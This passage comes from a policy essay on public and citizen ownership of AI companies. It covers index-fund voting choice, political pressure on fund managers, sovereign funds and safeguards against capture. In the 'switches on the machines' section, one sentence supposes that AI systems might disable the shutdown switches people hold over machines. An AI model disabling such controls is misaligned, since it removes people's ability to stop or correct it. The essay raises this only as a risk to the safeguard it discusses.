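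Defenders such as Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock reply that stakes this large make some monitoring worthwhile even at low fees. A manager can also apply what it learns about an issue such as executive pay to thousands of companies. In *Shareholder Monitoring through Voting*, Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied proxy contests, in which outside investors try to replace a company's directors, and concluded that passive funds are engaged shareholders when the stakes are high. This is good evidence about contests, but they are rare and attract much attention. Vanguard alone faces around 170,000 votes a year at 13,000 companies, and most of those votes get no publicity.

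The usual answer to Coates is that large shareholders help keep executives accountable. An investor who wants to remove a bad board can put the case to a few fund managers instead of millions of savers. The managers also limit their own role. Vanguard Portfolio Management promises in its *Proxy Voting Policy for U.S. Portfolio Companies* that its funds will not nominate directors or submit shareholder proposals. That should reassure Coates somewhat, but it supports Bebchuk and Hirst, because funds that never nominate directors have to choose from candidates nominated by others.

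### Pressure from politicians

The managers came under political attack after they began to support more proposals on climate change and social issues. BlackRock's head, Larry Fink, had written letters to chief executives urging companies to serve a social purpose and reduce climate risk. In 2021 Texas barred government bodies in the state from doing business with managers that boycotted oil and gas companies. In 2022 conservative senators proposed a law that would have made managers of passive funds follow their investors' voting instructions.

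In November 2024, eleven states sued all three managers, claiming that their climate activism had reduced coal production and raised energy prices. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission backed the states' position in May 2025.

Brav and colleagues think the managers had moved toward climate activism because their clients wanted it, and then expanded voting choice to escape criticism from both sides. The managers may therefore have given up votes to protect themselves rather than to serve savers. Savers can still benefit, but a manager with this motive has little reason to spend money on making the choice a good one.

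Politicians have also attacked proxy advisers, the firms that research ballots and recommend how to vote. In October 2025, Glass Lewis, one of the two largest, said it would stop publishing its standard recommendations, according to ThinkAdvisor (2025). Republican leaders had criticized it for supporting environmental and social causes. Its main rival, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), said it would keep advising investors who want it to. Both firms write many of the voting policies that fund managers now offer to savers.

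### How pass-through voting works

Pass-through voting lets most savers choose a voting policy from a menu, rather than vote on each question themselves. The manager then applies that policy to their part of the fund. If someone owns a millionth of a fund that has 100 million Nvidia shares, their chosen policy determines how the fund votes 100 of them. The manager continues to vote the shares of anyone who makes no choice.

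BlackRock began letting clients choose how their shares are voted in January 2022, starting with institutions such as pension funds. These institutions can choose from 16 outside voting policies or, in some cases, write their own. BlackRock added a trial for individuals in 2024. In June 2026, it managed $8.79 trillion in index shares. Clients with $3.96 trillion of this could take part, and clients with $923 billion, or 23% of the eligible money, did.

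By March 2025, more than 25,000 investors in State Street's American funds had joined its program, according to State Street Global Advisors (2025). More than 60 institutions had also joined, accounting for about 12% of the eligible institutional money.

Vanguard is the best guide to how ordinary people behave, because most of its clients are individuals. It began letting investors choose a voting policy in 2023, with a few funds. In early 2026 it added 17 more, including its $1.5 trillion S&P 500 fund, which brought the number of eligible investors to about 22 million (Vanguard, 2026). Joining also became easier, because Broadridge, which runs the website where many Americans vote the shares they own directly, now lets them pick a policy for their funds right after they vote (Broadridge, 2026).

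Vanguard (2026) announced in September that the number of investors participating in the program had grown from 82,000 to 507,000 in a year, and their assets from $9 billion to $151 billion. But eligible assets had grown almost as fast, from $264 billion to about $4 trillion, so the participating share rose only from 3.4% to 3.8%. About 2.3% of eligible investors took part, although 57% of investors in Vanguard's own research had said they wanted to.

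Some of the growth also came from other intermediaries. The average participant had about $110,000 in the program in 2025 and almost $300,000 in 2026, which suggests that large accounts joined. Nearly 80 sponsors of retirement plans, usually employers, now take part on behalf of more than a million workers. A sponsor may either let workers choose a policy or choose one for them. An employer that chooses for its workers has a reason to favor a policy that supports management.

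### What investors chose

Vanguard's menu has always included Vanguard's own policy, a policy of voting as each company's board recommends, and a Glass Lewis policy that favors environmental and social goals. In 2025 Vanguard added a policy from the proxy adviser Egan-Jones that rejects such goals unless they make the company more valuable. It also replaced the option of not voting with "mirror voting", which splits an investor's votes in the same proportions as everyone else's. The table shows how participants divided their money among the policies, according to Vanguard.

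| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Vanguard's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones, shareholder value | – | – | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis, environmental and social | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Not voting, later mirror voting | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

The most popular choice in 2026 was to follow the board. Vanguard nearly always does that anyway, so two thirds of the participating money is voted almost exactly as Vanguard would vote it. Only the Egan-Jones and Glass Lewis policies, which cover the other 34%, differ much from Vanguard's. If investors in all of Vanguard's funds took part at the current rate and made the same choices, those two policies would control only about 0.12% of Nvidia's shares.

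People with strong views about companies don't necessarily take part either. One fund in the study by Brav and colleagues buys shares only in companies that meet environmental and social standards, so its investors had already shown an interest in these questions. Even there, investors with about 95% of the money made no choice, and Vanguard continued to vote their shares. Among those who did take part, investors with 80% of the money chose the Glass Lewis policy.

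Savers also have trouble knowing what they are choosing. Egan-Jones and Vanguard both vote against almost all social and environmental proposals. A saver who picks Egan-Jones to stop Vanguard from supporting climate proposals therefore changes almost none of those votes, but changes many votes on executive pay.

The Glass Lewis policy is less predictable. Brav and colleagues looked at 1,014 votes on directors in which it differed from the firm's standard advice. They could match 664 of these votes to a rule in the written guidelines, but not the other 350. Savers who don't trust Vanguard's judgment may be relying on Glass Lewis's instead. The manager pays Glass Lewis a flat fee however well it votes.

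### What would happen if everyone chose?

Brav and colleagues also estimated how votes would have changed if all investors in Vanguard's index funds had chosen voting policies in the same proportions as the 2025 participants. Of 132 close votes that year, 14 would have gone the other way, mostly against management. But in 2024, two Tesla proposals that passed with Vanguard's support would have failed. One called for decisions by simple majority instead of a larger one, and the other would have let shareholders vote on the whole board every year. Voting choice takes power away from the manager, which helps executives whenever the manager was challenging them.

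In his *Comments on The Proxy Voting Revolution* (2026), the law professor Merritt Fox doubts that these results reflect what investors want. The Glass Lewis and Egan-Jones policies appeal to people with opposite views, yet they voted the same way in 11 of the 14 cases. He suspects the menu may mostly add noise. He also suggests that outsiders may be more willing than Vanguard to oppose management, as both policies did in 10 of those 11 cases.

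Fox also points out that the investors who took part held only 2.8% of the money in the study, and that many of the others may be content to let Vanguard decide. If they had to choose, many would probably pick Vanguard's policy, and fewer than 14 votes would change. This seems right, and the 2026 figures support it in a different way, since even more of the new money went to following the board.

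### An account for every citizen

A citizen with an account in a national AI fund would be more like an individual saver at Vanguard than a pension fund that invests through BlackRock and has staff to read ballots. Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2019) found that individual shareholders vote more when they own a larger stake and when the company is smaller. The fund would give each person a tiny stake in some of the largest companies in the world, so turnout would probably be low. Publicity might raise it, and so might asking people to choose a voting policy when they claim their accounts.

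When few people choose a voting policy, the default for everyone else matters more than the range of policies offered. If a fund owned half of an AI company, as under the Sanders bill, and 3% of citizens chose a policy, the default would apply to the other 97%.

- If the fund's board votes the remaining shares, it controls 48.5% of the company's shares. The accounts give almost no protection against a board that a president or a party has captured.
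- If those shares go unvoted, the fund casts votes for only 1.5% of the company. A founder with 25% would then have about 57% of the votes cast, assuming that 70% of the other private shares vote.
- If the fund votes those shares in the same proportions as the people who did choose, about 10 million Americans direct the votes of 340 million. A campaign that signed up another five million people, or 1.5% of the population, would direct a third of the fund's votes.

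According to Duke Fuqua's *The Proxy Voting Revolution*, Brav prefers the first rule for private managers because it keeps a professional in charge. That makes sense at Vanguard, where unhappy savers can move their money to a competitor. The case for leaving the votes with the board is weaker for a national fund, because citizens couldn't leave it and politicians might choose its board.

High participation would make the fund's board less worth capturing, but citizens would not necessarily gain the power it lost. Suppose 80% of people chose a voting policy, and their choices split the way those of Vanguard's investors did in 2026. The board would still vote about 42% of the fund's shares, including those of people who chose its policy. Another 30% would automatically follow management. Since the fund owns half of the company, executives would start every vote with 15% of the company's shares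 on their side, plus whatever the founders own.

Citizens may choose differently from Vanguard's investors, who are probably older and richer than the average adult. Among people with Vanguard accounts, 38% of those under 30 chose the Glass Lewis policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80. A national menu could also leave out the option of following management's recommendations, because that option does nothing to hold executives accountable.

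AI could make a fixed menu unnecessary. Professional voting teams can already use it for research, for instance through a tool from the software company Tumelo (BetaNXT, 2026). A citizen's AI assistant could ask about the person's views, read every company's filings and vote on each proposal. People don't vote now mainly because of the time it takes, and an assistant would need far less than an evening of it. But if most citizens used assistants from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, those companies could influence the election of their own directors. A fund that allowed such assistants should at least bar each one from advising on votes at the company that built it or at that company's competitors.

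## How the cases compare, and which safeguards worked

The table compares the nine groups of cases. Its last column shows what somebody misused or could misuse: the votes, income, assets or rules.

| Case | Who holds the shares | Who votes them | Who can remove the holder | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill, a tax of half of each large AI company | A federal fund | Seven commissioners | The President, perhaps at will | All four forms possible |
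| OpenAI's wealth fund and children's accounts | Undecided for the fund; trustees for the accounts | Undecided | Undecided | All four possible until someone writes the rules |
| Bostrom's AGI company, with shares on sale worldwide | Investors, and funds on behalf of the poor | Mostly founders, in his example | Nobody can outvote the founders; governments control many of the funds | Votes and income at the company, all four inside the funds |
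| OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust | A charity; a small group of trustees | The charity's directors; the trustees | Attorneys general can sue the charity; founders and employees can overrule the trust | Votes and rules possible, no public evidence of private gain |
| Voucher funds in Czechoslovakia and Russia | Funds; in Russia mostly workers and managers | Fund managers; company directors | Investors on paper, usually too late | All four occurred |
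| Citizens' shares in Iran and Bolivia | Provincial companies; pension managers | The same bodies | Cooperative members on paper; the government | Assets and rules, and a brief attempt on the votes in Iran |
| State funds in Alaska and Norway | A state corporation; the central bank | The same bodies | Elected politicians | Open changes to the rules; theft at Malaysia's 1MDB |
| Workers' shares in Sweden and America | Regional funds; a trustee for each company's plan | Fund boards; mostly the trustee | The government; usually the company's board | Rules in Sweden; income in America, through overpriced purchases |
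| Index funds | BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street | Mostly the managers | Savers can leave, if their pension plan has an alternative | Votes possible |

In most of these cases, the beneficiaries have no practical way to remove the holder. A president, a company's board or a group of founders can remove the holder but may not want to.

Nine groups of cases can't show exactly what any one safeguard achieved. Norway, for example, has honest courts as well as careful rules, so its fund might have survived with weaker rules. The most useful evidence comes from times when someone powerful had a reason to break a rule and either broke it or was unable to.

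### Accounts that people cannot sell

In *Social Wealth Fund For America*, Bruenig (2018), who founded the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, proposes giving every citizen over 17 one share in a national fund. Owners could not sell the share or leave it to their children, and it would go back to the fund when they died. They could follow its value on a website, which Bruenig admits is partly a "communications gimmick".

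Alaska offers a good precedent for giving people a payment they notice. Before Governor Jay Hammond created the state's fund, he gave residents a tax credit and found that almost nobody remembered it, so he decided that any later program should put a check in everyone's hand. In a 2017 survey that Bruenig cites, 64% of Alaskans preferred a new state income tax to a smaller dividend. Legislators have still paid less than the dividend formula provides, because no Alaskan has a legal right to the full amount.

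An account in a person's own name should be harder to take away than the collective claim that Bolivians had. But the owner of a share in this American fund couldn't sell it, bequeath it, vote it or cash it in. A court might well treat it as a benefit that Congress could change, like any other.

Some limit on sales is necessary, since Russians who needed cash sold their vouchers and kept no claim. Danish unions suggested a milder limit in 1971. People could sell their certificates after seven years, but only back to the fund, so the shares would not end up with rich buyers. A limit on sales also needs a limit on borrowing, or people will effectively sell by pledging their future payments to a lender. Trammell and Ho point out that Americans already can't borrow against Social Security.

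A strict ban on sales would prevent people from escaping a bad manager by cashing out. Czech investors gained when the 1998 reform let them do this. Letting people move their account to another manager, but not turn it into cash, would preserve most of that protection.

### A stake without votes

*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) recommends small passive stakes in AI companies that benefit from public computing power, contracts or energy. A separate fund would hold the stakes, outside any ministry that regulates the companies or buys from them. The law would cap or suspend the fund's votes, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a purely financial role.

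Kalash also expects companies to see such a stake as political insurance, so the proposal includes firm rules against special treatment in antitrust cases, liability suits, government contracts or bankruptcy. These are good rules, but the government that owned the shares would also have to enforce them.

How much influence a fund loses by not voting depends on the size of its stake. If a founder has a fraction f of the votes and a fund with fraction p doesn't vote, the founder has f/(1 − p) of the votes that remain. A founder with 25% would have about 26% if a 5% fund didn't vote, but 50% if a 50% fund didn't. Bruenig calls not voting "a serious mistake" because it leaves the richest shareholders in charge. He is right about large stakes, but at 5% the public gives up very little influence.

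Sweden's cap on each fund's votes was a compromise that left both union officials and workers with little influence. The Intel stake is a worse model because its votes mostly support the board.

Even a small passive fund needs some protection against tunnelling. Trammell and Ho mention that companies could let minority shareholders veto certain changes. A fund could give up its other votes and keep a veto over deals between the company and the people who control it.

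### Who appoints the holder

Under Bruenig's plan, the Treasury would own a corporation that runs the fund. It would appoint the corporation's board, chair and auditor and could give it binding instructions, but would stay out of daily management. This makes government control more explicit than the Sanders bill does, since that bill relies on an independence that the courts may not allow. The weak point of Bruenig's plan is that the Treasury would appoint both the board and the auditor who is supposed to check it.

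The cases support dividing these powers. Malaysia's prime minister held too many of them at 1MDB, whereas Norway splits them among parliament, a ministry and the central bank. Iran banned ministries from voting the citizens' shares, and the ban held because parliament enforced it against the cabinet.

Norway's success doesn't depend only on investing abroad. By Bruenig's figures, state companies, a smaller domestic fund and local government funds together held over a third of the shares on the Oslo stock exchange. A well-run state can apparently own a lot of its own economy without looting it, though this doesn't show that a badly run one could.

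Staggered terms also help. If seven commissioners served seven years each and one term ended every year, a president would normally need four years to appoint a majority, as long as the president couldn't dismiss the others. But this protection also keeps bad commissioners in office, and a board that picks its own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, can stay bad indefinitely.

### Panels drawn by lot

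In *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026) want randomly chosen investors to decide, or at least recommend, how an index fund votes on environmental, social and political questions. They reject elections because investors who don't read a company's ballot won't read candidates' statements either. They also argue that if investors did start choosing among ready-made voting policies, power would move from the fund managers to the few firms that write the policies.

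Their model is the citizens' assembly, which governments have used for subjects such as abortion and climate policy. Organizers invite people at random and adjust the sample to match the population. They pay between 50 and several hundred members to attend, read briefings, question experts and discuss the subject in small groups. A panel member has one vote in perhaps 150 and paid time to think, so learning about the question is worth the effort.

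A panel of 150 investors is accurate enough if it is truly random. If 60% of all investors would favor a proposal after studying it, such a panel would fail to give it a majority only about 1% of the time. But people can decline the invitation, and those who accept may not be representative. Suppose a fifth of investors have strong views and 15% of them accept, while only 5% of the others do. People with strong views would then fill 43% of the seats.

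According to the Wheeler Institute's *Democratising Corporate Governance*, critics raised this problem when the three presented their idea, worrying that it would leave out busy single parents. Landemore replied that good pay and random selection reduce the risk, and that parliaments are far less representative. Pay probably helps, because it attracts people who would otherwise not take part. Quotas for age or income help less, because even a panel with the right number of young people can have ones who aren't typical of young people generally.

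A panel is also small enough to bribe. Paying 76 of 150 members $1 million each would cost $76 million, which is cheap for someone who stands to gain $700 million. But the briber would have to find 76 willing strangers in a few weeks without anyone reporting it, and start again with the next panel. It would be easier to influence whoever chooses the questions and the experts. Hart and colleagues themselves stress that setting the agenda can matter more than deciding.

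None of the nine groups of cases used such a panel. Rob Bauer and Emmeline Cooper pioneered the idea with a Dutch pension fund, and Hart and colleagues also cite juries. People in countries with jury trials trust their judges more, but those countries differ in many other ways. There is better evidence that panels can deliberate sensibly than that they can resist someone who wants control of a trillion-dollar company.

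Under the proposal, one citizens' assembly would cover a whole fund, because 500 companies would otherwise need 500 assemblies and a decision at one company affects others. In an AI fund, that assembly could ask every developer to slow down at the same time. Citizens might want that, but it could break the Sanders bill's rule against coordinating competitors. The assembly's amateur members would also struggle to notice that a company was overpaying a supplier tied to its founder.

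### Constitutional protection

When money ran short, Alaska's politicians cut the dividend but couldn't spend the principal, which the constitution protects. This is the clearest evidence for any of the safeguards, because the same politicians faced both rules at the same time.

A constitution can also protect a payout, but someone has to choose the formula first. Bruenig suggests paying out 4% of the fund's average value over five years. A fund worth $8, $9, $10, $11 and $12 trillion in those years would average $10 trillion and pay out $400 billion, or $1,600 each for 250 million adults.

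Averaging makes payments steadier, but it is risky for a fund that owns only AI shares. If the fund stayed at $10 trillion for four years and then fell to $5 trillion, the formula would still pay out $360 billion, or 7.2% of what was left. The Sanders bill averages over a single year, so its limit would fall with the market, and people would lose half their payment when they might need it most. Either formula could turn out to be a mistake, and writing it into a constitution would make the mistake very hard to correct. A guaranteed payout would also take priority over spending on schools and hospitals every year.

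In the United States, a constitutional amendment needs the approval of two thirds of each chamber of Congress and three quarters of the states. Canada's rule that the provinces must agree to changes in the national pension fund is more realistic for most countries. Bruenig would let Congress or the Treasury set the percentage, so either could cut it.

### Fees, disclosure and insider deals

A very large fund can be managed cheaply. Norway's global fund cost 0.06% of its assets to run in 2017, according to Bruenig, while Czech managers could charge 2%. On a $7 trillion fund, 0.06% would be $4.2 billion a year, or about $12 per American, and 2% would be $140 billion, or about $412. The U.S. Senate's text of the Sanders bill limits staff pay at the commission but not the commission's total costs, which come out of the fund.

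A fee limit doesn't give a manager a reason to do the job well. In Ellerman's example, a manager earned 90 cents a year for honest work and about $99 for a theft. Lower fees widen that gap. They also leave little money to monitor companies, as with the index funds.

A ban on insider deals addresses the theft directly, and it works best when beneficiaries can go to court. A former Constellis employee won a judgment over the price his stock ownership plan had paid, whereas many Czech managers emptied funds without breaking the law. The ban also slows honest deals, and a trustee who fears lawsuits may turn down good ones.

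Disclosure is the least demanding safeguard and the one most popular with the funds. In 2008 the 26 founding members of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF) wrote 24 standards for running a state fund. Türkiye Wealth Fund's *Efforts to Regulate Sovereign Wealth Funds (SWF)* groups them into five on legal framework and economic policy, twelve on institutions and management, and seven on investment and risk. One standard requires a sound legal framework that supports the fund's stated objectives.

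Under IFSWF's *Santiago Principles*, members adopt the standards voluntarily, local law overrides them, and each fund publishes an assessment of itself, normally every three years. The standards couldn't have stopped Norway's parliament from suspending the ethical rules or Alaska's legislature from cutting the dividend. Because funds assess themselves, a manager who is stealing from a fund can also hide the theft by publishing a favorable assessment.

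Global SWF's *Call for Action* (2023) says the Santiago Principles are in "dire need" of a complete rewrite. Das, in *Understanding the Santiago Principles*, replies that critics mistake a broad system of governance for a set of transparency guidelines. He advises the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, so he isn't neutral, but he is right that the principles cover much more than disclosure. Their main weakness is that nobody outside the fund can enforce them, and a rewrite wouldn't change that. They would be a useful checklist for drafting a law to govern an AI fund.

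### Several competing holders

Hart and colleagues cite a proposal by Eric Posner, Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl to break up the largest fund managers. A country could likewise divide a public AI stake among ten funds and let citizens move their accounts between them. Anyone who wanted to control the stake's votes would then have to capture several funds, and a bad manager would lose customers.

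But people must be able to leave. Czechs had hundreds of funds to choose from, but most could not leave once they had handed over their vouchers. Iran divided its citizens' shares among 30 provincial companies, which gave people no choice of manager and made each company weak. Most American workplace pension plans offer few good alternatives to their index fund, so even BlackRock's and Vanguard's customers are less free to leave than they seem.

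Competition among funds also weakens the public's position against a founder. If ten funds split half of an AI company equally, each would own 5%, and a founder with 25% would own five times as much as any of them. Each fund would also get only a twentieth of the benefit from stopping a bad deal. And the funds may merge over time, since large ones are cheaper to run.

### Switches on the machines

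The economists Trammell and Ho go furthest, describing a system in which each citizen would own some valuable equipment with a device that lets its owner direct it, shut it down or destroy it. People could then switch off their machines as workers now go on strike. Trammell and Ho concede that the idea sounds "cartoonish" and that doing it badly would bring immense risks, and they present it mainly as an extreme case of direct control.

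Nobody has tried this, but the problem of small votes would be worse here. Someone who switches off one 340-millionth of the country's machines loses all the income from that slice and changes almost nothing. Even if 4% of people did it, 96% of the machines would keep running. A strike would need something like a union to organize it, and the union's officials would be intermediaries too.

Large machines cause another difficulty. If any one of a million owners could shut down a power station, one angry person could cause a blackout. If a shutdown required a majority, whoever controlled the system that counted the signals would be a new intermediary. Bostrom's proposal to give the keys to several countries would make coordination easier, but citizens would then depend on their governments.

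Still, a switch is the only one of the eight safeguards that doesn't need a court. The other seven fail if the people with the robots stop obeying the law, but a switch might work even then, unless those people or their AI systems had already disabled it.

### Influence or safety from capture

A fund could use its votes to protect the public, but those votes also make it worth capturing. When State Street pressed companies with few women on their boards to appoint more, BlackRock and Vanguard joined in, and 495 companies added at least one woman. Hart and colleagues compare the effect to that of a government rule. People may call this good stewardship or capture depending on whether they like the goal, but savers had no vote on it.

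A holder told to care only about returns still has wide discretion over how to vote. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street all said that was their duty, yet they voted the same way on only 31% of a hundred environmental and social proposals at large American companies. Vanguard opposed 72% of the proposals, BlackRock 45% and State Street 28%. A commissioner with the same instruction would have just as much room to follow a minister's wishes.

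Spreading the votes among citizens makes them harder to capture, but most go unused. Bruenig describes a proposal by Lynn Stout and Sergio Gramitto to let citizens vote on a website or hand their votes to an organization they trust, such as a union or an environmental group. Vanguard's experience suggests that few would do either.

For the early years, he slightly prefers to let the Treasury write voting guidelines, for instance on executive pay. He doubts that very rich people would on average vote better than an elected government. He may be right about the average, but the main danger is that one bad Treasury guideline would apply to every company at once, whereas rich shareholders often disagree with one another.

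The danger is smaller in his plan than in the Sanders bill because his fund would grow slowly. He suggests a one-time tax of 3% of companies' market value and about 0.5% a year after that. If companies paid in shares, the fund would own about 12% of each company after 20 years. Whoever captured a fund of that size could do some harm but couldn't run the economy.

The conflict is easier to manage if the fund handles votes by type. It could always vote against insider deals, leave public questions such as safety to a panel, and abstain on the rest. But some votes belong to more than one type. Replacing a chief executive who hid a dangerous test result is a question of both management and safety, so whoever classifies the vote has a good deal of power.

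### The gaps in the AI proposals

The main weakness of the Sanders bill is that it does little to prevent political control. The bill requires an annual report on what the fund's representatives do in boardrooms, but the report may omit confidential information that could affect the share price, which probably covers most of what matters. The American Action Forum says other directors might go along with the fund's representatives out of fear of the government. If a panel decided the public questions, a president would have less reason to dismiss commissioners. Congress could still withhold the payout, and citizens would have no individual accounts to support a claim to it.

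OpenAI's fund could combine a passive 5% stake with personal accounts and a veto over insider deals. That would protect a small amount of money quite well, but it would give the public no say in how OpenAI develops AI. That would remain a matter for regulators, whose government would own some of OpenAI's shares.

Bostrom's model protects investors from the host state, but it doesn't protect poor people from the funds that hold shares for them. Letting people switch funds would help, but many poor countries wouldn't have another fund people could trust.

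The main gap in both the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust is that nobody can demand an explanation on behalf of the people they serve. A panel drawn by lottery from the whole world could choose some of the Foundation's directors and two of Anthropic's trustees. If the panel had 150 members, about six would be American and more than 50 would come from India and China combined. No register of the world's population exists, so someone would have to design the lottery, and it shouldn't be the companies. Anthropic's founders and employees could still overrule the trustees the panel chose.
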